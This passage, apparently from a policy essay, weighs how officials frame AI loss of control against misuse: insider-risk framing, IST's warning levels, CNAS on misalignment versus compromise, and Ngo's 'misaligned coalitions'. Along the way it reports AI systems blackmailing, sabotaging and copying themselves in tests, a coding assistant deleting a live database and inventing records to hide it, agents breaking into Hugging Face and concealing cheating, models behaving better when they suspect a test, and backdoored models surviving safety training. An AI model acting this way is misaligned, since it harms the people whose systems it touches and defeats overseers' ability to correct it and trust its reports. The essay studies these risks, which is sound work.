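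Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a similar choice in 2024. He wrote a piece for the Carnegie Endowment about safety commitments that companies could make in advance, and his main example was a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. Two years earlier he had written at length about how AI systems might defeat humanity, so he did not think misuse was the only danger.

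The two cases show that people who feared loss of control sometimes raised misuse first, but they don't establish a general reason. Amodei's stated reason was timing, which would apply even if officials had no preference between villains. Other advocates may have started with terrorists because they expected officials to laugh at warnings about a misaligned AI system. If so, the lack of a human enemy would partly explain the attention gap, but only because of what advocates expected from officials, whether or not they were right. ControlAI's success suggests that some advocates could have been bolder, although the lawmakers involved were self-selected.

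The lack of a human enemy probably reduced attention to loss of control, but mostly indirectly, because no existing agency was responsible for the problem and any remedy would fall on the developers. There is much weaker evidence that officials are psychologically unable to see a machine as a threat, and their behaviour after July 2026 counts against that claim. But many of them soon shifted their attention to human culprits, including OpenAI, China and criminals who might copy the agents' methods, as the villain explanation predicts.

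### Whether misuse crowded out loss of control or let it in

Attention to misuse did not necessarily reduce attention to loss of control. One reason to think it did is that people have limited time. A parliamentarian with a few staff may have time for only one meeting about AI catastrophes, and an engineer who spends a month testing whether a model can help make a pathogen is not testing whether it resists being shut down.

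A government might also decide that it has dealt with extreme risks once it has dealt with terrorists. An office built on the four senators' framework of April 2024 could have approved a model after checking that it would not help anyone make a weapon, without asking whether it might close a city's water valves to cool computers. The office's tests of hacking ability might have shown that the model could break into a waterworks, but they would not have shown whether it would do so without being told to.

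The argument for treating misuse as a gateway to work on misalignment is that defences against one danger often help with the other. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* says this of changes to the model itself, such as better alignment, protection for its weights, and filters on its inputs and outputs, each of which could reduce several risks at once. President Biden's executive order required companies to report their tests of the most powerful models, whether officials feared a malicious human or a misaligned system. Governments that built test laboratories and hired engineers to study cyberattacks could later use both to study how to keep AI systems under control.

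The British institute's hacking challenge also revealed agents taking actions that nobody had approved. An institute without the engineers to run such tests would have missed these actions. But the Hugging Face attack began with a test of hacking ability, so a government that builds more of these tests to guard against criminals could create new chances for agents to escape.

Figures for money and staff can support either side of the argument, depending on whether one counts the share devoted to control or the total amount. For example, an institute might have 20 researchers, 10 of whom work on control. If fear of terrorists brings in more money, it might grow to 200 researchers, 40 of whom work on control. The share working on control would have fallen from a half to a fifth, which looks like displacement, but the number would have quadrupled, which looks like a gateway. The number probably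 matters more for the risk itself, but the share may have more influence on which warnings reach a minister.

Sunstein's first condition for public support, that action should seem cheap, also supports the gateway argument. Adding a control team to an existing institute costs far less than founding an institute for a danger that many people still regard as fiction. Britain is an imperfect example because Rishi Sunak cited both misuse and loss of control when he announced the original institute, so it is unclear whether either danger alone would have been enough to get it built.

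The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Lutnick told to focus on weapons, cyberattacks and foreign AI, could provide a clearer test. If it now uses the staff and model access it gained for that work to check whether American AI agents evade control, concern about misuse will have led to work on misalignment. If the weapons work leaves no time for those checks, the case that concern about misuse displaces work on misalignment will be stronger.

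## Describing a misaligned system in terms officials already use

If officials neglect misaligned AI because it fits none of their categories, researchers could try describing it in terms of a category officials already use. Three groups of researchers did this for American national security officials between February and June 2026. Richard Ngo, a researcher who had worked on the question at OpenAI, had gone further in 2024 by proposing to stop separating misaligned machines from malicious humans at all.

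### The model as an insider

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that a misaligned AI model meets most official definitions of an insider except for the word "person". The memo, which Mark Beall co-wrote, was written for Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network. It summarises an insider as someone with authorised access to an organisation's information, networks or staff who takes actions that can damage national security. The US government's 2012 definition covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", so an official can apply it without deciding whether software can feel malice.

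AI models have access to sensitive systems. They now run on the Pentagon's classified networks, and its GenAI.mil service has more than 1.3 million users. In experiments, models have blackmailed people, sabotaged work and tried to copy themselves elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues match each behaviour to an offence that security officers already look for, though they acknowledge that a model which misbehaves in a contrived test may not do so in actual use. Their human examples include Terry Childs, a network engineer who denied San Francisco administrative control over parts of its network. An AI agent running a waterworks would be doing much the same if it locked out the staff.

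They want the government to test each model adversarially in the setting where it will work, monitor it continuously, and add controls that would limit the damage if it got past the tests and the monitors. They also ask for written grounds for revoking a model's access. Agencies already treat cleared staff similarly, vetting them continuously and recording their activity on classified networks.

The insider category suits machines partly because officials had been broadening it for other reasons. Britain's authority on personnel security long defined an insider as a person who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. Since 2023 its definition has covered any person who has or had authorised access, which includes the entire workforce. To apply the old wording to an AI agent, an official would have had to establish what the agent intended. In *I'm Sorry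 Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) describe this change but prefer a definition closer to the old one, in which an insider is a person who betrays trust. That definition fits a machine less well, since betrayal suggests a loyalty that the machine may never have had.

Pistillo and colleagues go too far when they call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human staff. Before an agency trusts an analyst, investigators can look into her debts, foreign contacts and conduct in earlier jobs, but a new model has no such past. In *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, Pistillo and Stix (2025) had earlier suggested a metaphorical "background check", in which testers look for evidence against a model because no test can prove that it is reliable.

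But a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) reports that in some misalignment tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved more. A job applicant may also behave better in an interview, but investigators can check bank records that she cannot change.

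DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment when AI becomes the insider threat* (2025), a law firm's note, lists what restrains human wrongdoers, including disciplinary action, fines, prison and the loss of a licence. It is uncertain whether these would deter an AI agent, so it makes sense that Pistillo and colleagues' measures all concern detecting and containing misconduct. An agency will also be more tempted to keep a misaligned model than a disloyal analyst, because withdrawing the model may mean losing a tool that thousands of analysts use every day.

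An insider programme is also meant to protect the organisation that granted the access. The data-centre agent was an insider at the company that wanted its computers cooled, and it served that company's interests, but it was an intruder at the waterworks. OpenAI's agents were likewise outsiders to Hugging Face. An insider-risk office would have caught either case only if its job covered harm to other people's systems.

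It can also be unclear whom the model should be loyal to. Pistillo and Stix point out that a model can follow its developer's rules and still conflict with the agency using it, for instance when the agency wants help with cyberattacks or weapons research. The agency's security office might record the model as a disloyal insider even though the developer considers it well trained.

### Warning signs without an army

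During the Cold War, American intelligence analysts developed a method called "indications and warning" to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. They listed what an enemy would probably do before attacking, then watched for it. The US military still defines an indicator as information that reflects "the intention or capability of an adversary".

A report from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) applies the same method without an adversary. It defines an indicator as a behaviour that could signal progress towards loss of control, and an indication as a documented case of that behaviour. Steven Kelly, one of the report's three authors, is a retired FBI agent who also worked on the National Security Council staff, so at least one person with a security career found the adaptation natural.

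IST proposes seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation and drift. Goal misgeneralisation means a system has learned the wrong goal, but one that looked correct in training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still ran to the right. Drift is a gradual loss of safe behaviour after release.

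The indicators feed into a scale of warning levels, which IST compares to Britain's terrorism threat levels. In condensed form, the levels are:

| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies pointing to the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across several incidents in real use, or two or more indicators together |
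| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed, corrective measures do not work and harm is occurring at scale |

The scale lets officials respond to what systems do without first determining the systems' goals. It also suits a loss of control that develops gradually, as IST's working group expects.

The levels can be hard to apply. In 2025 a coding assistant deleted a company's live database after being told repeatedly to change nothing, invented more than 4,000 user records to hide the deletion, and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. IST finds deception, self-preservation and scheming in this kind of behaviour. Together with the concealment and the harm, these meet most of the conditions for level 4. But IST also describes the event as isolated and quickly contained, which sounds like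 level 2.

The Hugging Face attack would be just as hard to place on IST's scale. It began in a controlled test, as at level 1, but the agents then broke into a real company and hid evidence of cheating. IST published the scale five months before the attack and takes no formal position on the current level.

Some of the indications are also too broad. IST counts insecure code written by AI as goal misgeneralisation, citing an analysis of over 7,700 files that found vulnerabilities in about 12% of the code. Much of this could be bad programming, which greater capability would fix. If ordinary bugs count as indications, officials will learn to ignore the indications.

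The comparison with armies fails on speed and visibility. An army that plans to invade has to move tanks and fuel, which takes weeks and shows up in satellite photographs. IST concedes that AI systems act faster than people can respond, and that by level 4 a dangerous system may already be in wide use. The early signs also tend to appear in a developer's private records. Weeks before the July attack, OpenAI's staff saw agents communicating without permission in logs that an intelligence agency would not normally see.

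### Misaligned or compromised

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 accepted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". CNAS answers in terms that matter to a military planner. It argues that as models become more capable, lack of trust will increasingly limit what the armed forces can do with them. A model that plans operations well is more useful if it is connected to command systems, but commanders will hesitate to connect a model that might pursue the wrong objective.

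The armed forces have long tested weapons for reliability. In 1991 a timing error caused a Patriot missile battery to miss an incoming Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. Engineers can trace such an error through ordinary software, but not through a neural network, whose behaviour emerges from as many as trillions of learned numbers.

CNAS then separates misalignment from "adversarial compromise", in which an enemy tampers with a system. The two can look the same from outside, and many of the same tools detect both, but misalignment can arise in training without any enemy. This distinction is a useful warning to officials who are used to looking for an enemy. An agency that discovers a foreign back door can look for the intruder and restore a clean copy of the model. If ordinary training caused the fault, there may be no intruder or clean copy to find, and an investigation that looks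 only for spies could go on for months.

Security instincts can also mislead officials. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes the reasoning reveals an intention to deceive. An agency would naturally refuse to buy such a model. CNAS warns that this policy could encourage developers to train models to stop revealing the intention, without stopping the deception.

CNAS recommends that agencies test their controls with exercises in which a red team, playing a misaligned model with access to email and code, tries to get past them. It advises agencies that use AI for sensitive work to buy from at least two independent developers, so that one flaw does not affect every system and one company's model can check another's. It also recommends that the government add alignment to the work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and give outside experts security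 clearances in advance. Players in RAND's exercise similarly wanted a standing arrangement with AI laboratories.

Specialists disagree on where misalignment ends and compromise begins. Pistillo and Stix count a model that a malicious actor has poisoned as misaligned, whereas CNAS would call it compromised, so an official who read both could classify the same incident either way.

CNAS and Pistillo and colleagues also write mainly about AI that government agencies and their contractors use. Officials have a strong reason to read this work because it describes a danger in their own offices. But it does little to address the data-centre agent, an ordinary commercial product that no security agency had bought.

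### Ngo's misaligned coalitions

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk he described as a provocation, Ngo (2024) proposed dropping the division between misuse and misalignment, which he said was almost the only thing his fellow speakers seemed to agree on. He argued that once AI systems are agents, a person misuses one by telling it to go and do something on its own. From then on, the misused agent may behave identically to a misaligned one. Only the first step differs, and he doubted that it should decide how people classify threats.

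His technical argument is that engineers who try to stop misuse end up doing much of the work they would do to stop misalignment:

| To counter misalignment | To counter misuse |
|---|---|
| Monitor what the AI does | Monitor what users do with the AI |
| Detect a model that behaves well until it switches to another policy | Detect a back door that someone has planted |
| Stop one AI from passing another a hidden message that makes it misbehave | Stop a user from typing a prompt that makes the AI misbehave |

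His governance argument is that each label covers threats with opposite remedies. Restricting openly available models might hinder terrorists who want bioweapons, but a hostile state will have AI in any case, and open models could help the defenders. Misalignment covers equally varied problems, such as a misaligned model on a lone server in the Bahamas, one that a company has released to a million people, and one that runs throughout a major military.

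Ngo would instead ask about "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs trying to seize power illegitimately. The humans or the AIs might be in charge, or nobody might know which. He would sort coalitions by size. People who fear small ones, such as terrorist groups, worry about AI spreading too widely, while people who fear large ones worry about a few hands controlling it. He suspected that Democrats leaned towards the first worry and Republicans towards the second, and he hoped that a shared frame would keep the field from splitting along party lines.

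An earlier forum post, *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, made the related complaint that neither label fits ordinary, somewhat selfish people who accept a little extra risk of catastrophe in return for a large personal benefit. "Misuse" brings to mind a supervillain or an extremist, and "accident" an effect that nobody could have predicted. The writer was more worried about these ordinary people, since almost nobody wants to destroy the world.

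Ngo's definition is narrow because it requires an attempt to grab power. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and the data-centre agent was trying to get water for a cooling plant. All of them did serious harm, but none belonged to a coalition in his sense unless "power" means control of anything at all.

### Three cases with mixed culprits

Ngo's claim is easiest to judge in cases where a human and a machine both bear some responsibility. In the first case, criminals tell an agent to lock a waterworks' billing records and demand a ransom. The agent works out that the utility will pay sooner if people have no water, so it also closes the northern valves. People die, and the gang, which wanted money, is horrified to face a murder inquiry.

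Ngo is right for the first few hours, because engineers will isolate the waterworks whether the gang or the agent is in charge. After that, the difference matters a great deal. If the gang can no longer control the agent, paying the ransom will not open the valves. The gang might even help the police stop the agent, as OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have stolen passwords cancelled. A negotiator who treated the gang and the agent as one coalition could miss the chance to set one against the other.

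The second case is a model that a spy has secretly altered during training. It behaves normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, then sends documents abroad. Ngo's technical argument is strongest here. CNAS describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained models to misbehave when triggered. The models passed standard safety tests, and the hidden behaviour survived further safety training. Testers would face much the same difficulty if such behaviour had arisen without a spy.

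Once they find it, the cases again call for different responses. If there was a spy, the spy may have altered other models, and a government may want to expel diplomats. If there was no spy, the developer has to change how it trains its models, or the next one may have the same fault. Expelling diplomats would then be the kind of dangerous mistake that RAND's players feared when they did not know who had attacked.

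In the third case, the head of an AI company orders loyal staff to run a model without its safeguards and use it to collect blackmail material on legislators. The staff are authorised to run the model, and it does exactly what they ask. Google DeepMind's definitions of misuse and misalignment both require harm "against the developer's intent", so the case fits neither. Ngo's list of misaligned coalitions includes law-breaking corporations, so his frame covers a case that the usual division misses.

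It is less clear that shared technical defences would help. Even perfect customer vetting and model monitoring may not stop the culprits, because they run the vetting and read the monitoring reports. It might be more effective to require several people to approve any use of a model without safeguards, and to keep records that outside auditors can inspect.

### When obedience is the danger

The company head's plan works because the model is obedient. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse*, develop this into a reason for treating misalignment and misuse as separate risks. They discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future systems that surpass humans at virtually every kind of intellectual work. A misaligned AGI might take power for itself, while operators might take power by using an AGI that reliably does what they want. People can hardly carry out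 a long plan with a system they cannot control, so reducing the risk of misalignment can increase the risk of misuse.

They see the same pattern in present techniques. Developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers, partly to make it more helpful and honest, but this also makes it more useful to someone who asks for dangerous information. To counter this, developers also train the model to be harmless, but users keep finding ways around that training, and anyone who can retrain the model can cheaply undo it. The developers of constitutional AI, in which a model supplies much of the feedback, acknowledged that their method could make harmful systems easier to train.

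Corrigibility has the same drawback. A corrigible system lets people correct it or change its goals. A developer could make the data-centre agent reopen the valves whenever someone in authority told it to. A thief who stole the model's weights could give it new goals as easily as the developer could.

An official risk assessment that merges the two dangers could miss a shift from one to the other. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the chance of a takeover by a misaligned system is 4% and the chance of a takeover by people using an aligned one is 2%. A new training method then halves the first and doubles the second. The total is still about 6%, so an official who tracked only "misaligned coalitions" would conclude that the method had changed nothing. But most of the danger would now come from the people who control the system, and she should spend more on watching them.

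Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the tradeoff can be avoided. A system that served everyone's interests, including those of people outside the group that built it, would be harder to turn against them. Research that makes a model's behaviour stable under hostile prompts could reduce misuse without making the model more obedient. They also expect many policies to lower both risks, including independent assessment before release, clearer liability and efforts to reduce racing between companies. They call their conclusions speculative because they examined only a few techniques and AGI does not yet exist.

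Ngo's frame seems sensible for choosing those policies, because a government can adopt them without deciding which culprit it fears more. But the older division is better for judging an alignment method and for deciding what to do after an attack, when officials need to know whether anyone is still in control.

### What agencies have taken up

There is little sign that officials have adopted the insider label. In June 2026 Pistillo and colleagues wrote that existing insider-risk policies had yet to adapt to AI. They had reason to stress the gap because they were campaigning for a change, but an agency that had already made the change would have been their best example. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, observed that most security practitioners were not thinking about AI and most AI experts were not thinking about insider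 risk. No government appears to have adopted IST's warning levels or Ngo's coalitions either.

The US defence authorisation act for the 2026 financial year comes closest to official uptake. According to CNAS, section 1533 requires the Pentagon to develop standard ways of assessing AI models, section 1535 sets up a senior committee on policy for advanced AI, and section 6603 requires the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing models before buying them. Apollo Research (2025) welcomed section 1533 as closely reflecting one of its own priorities.

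In an October 2025 memo, Apollo used the Pentagon's own vocabulary to urge it to test for scheming. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles already required AI to be "reliable" and "governable", where "governable" means that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Pistillo and Stix argued that a scheming model would meet neither requirement. But Apollo also says that section 1533 reflects a priority in the White House's AI Action Plan, which was published three months before the memo, so the memo cannot have been the source of that priority.

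The act therefore shows that Congress wanted the Pentagon to test its AI models, which could include testing them for misalignment. It does not show that Congress accepted the machine as an insider or any other kind of enemy, because armies also assess and test ordinary equipment, such as trucks, before buying it.
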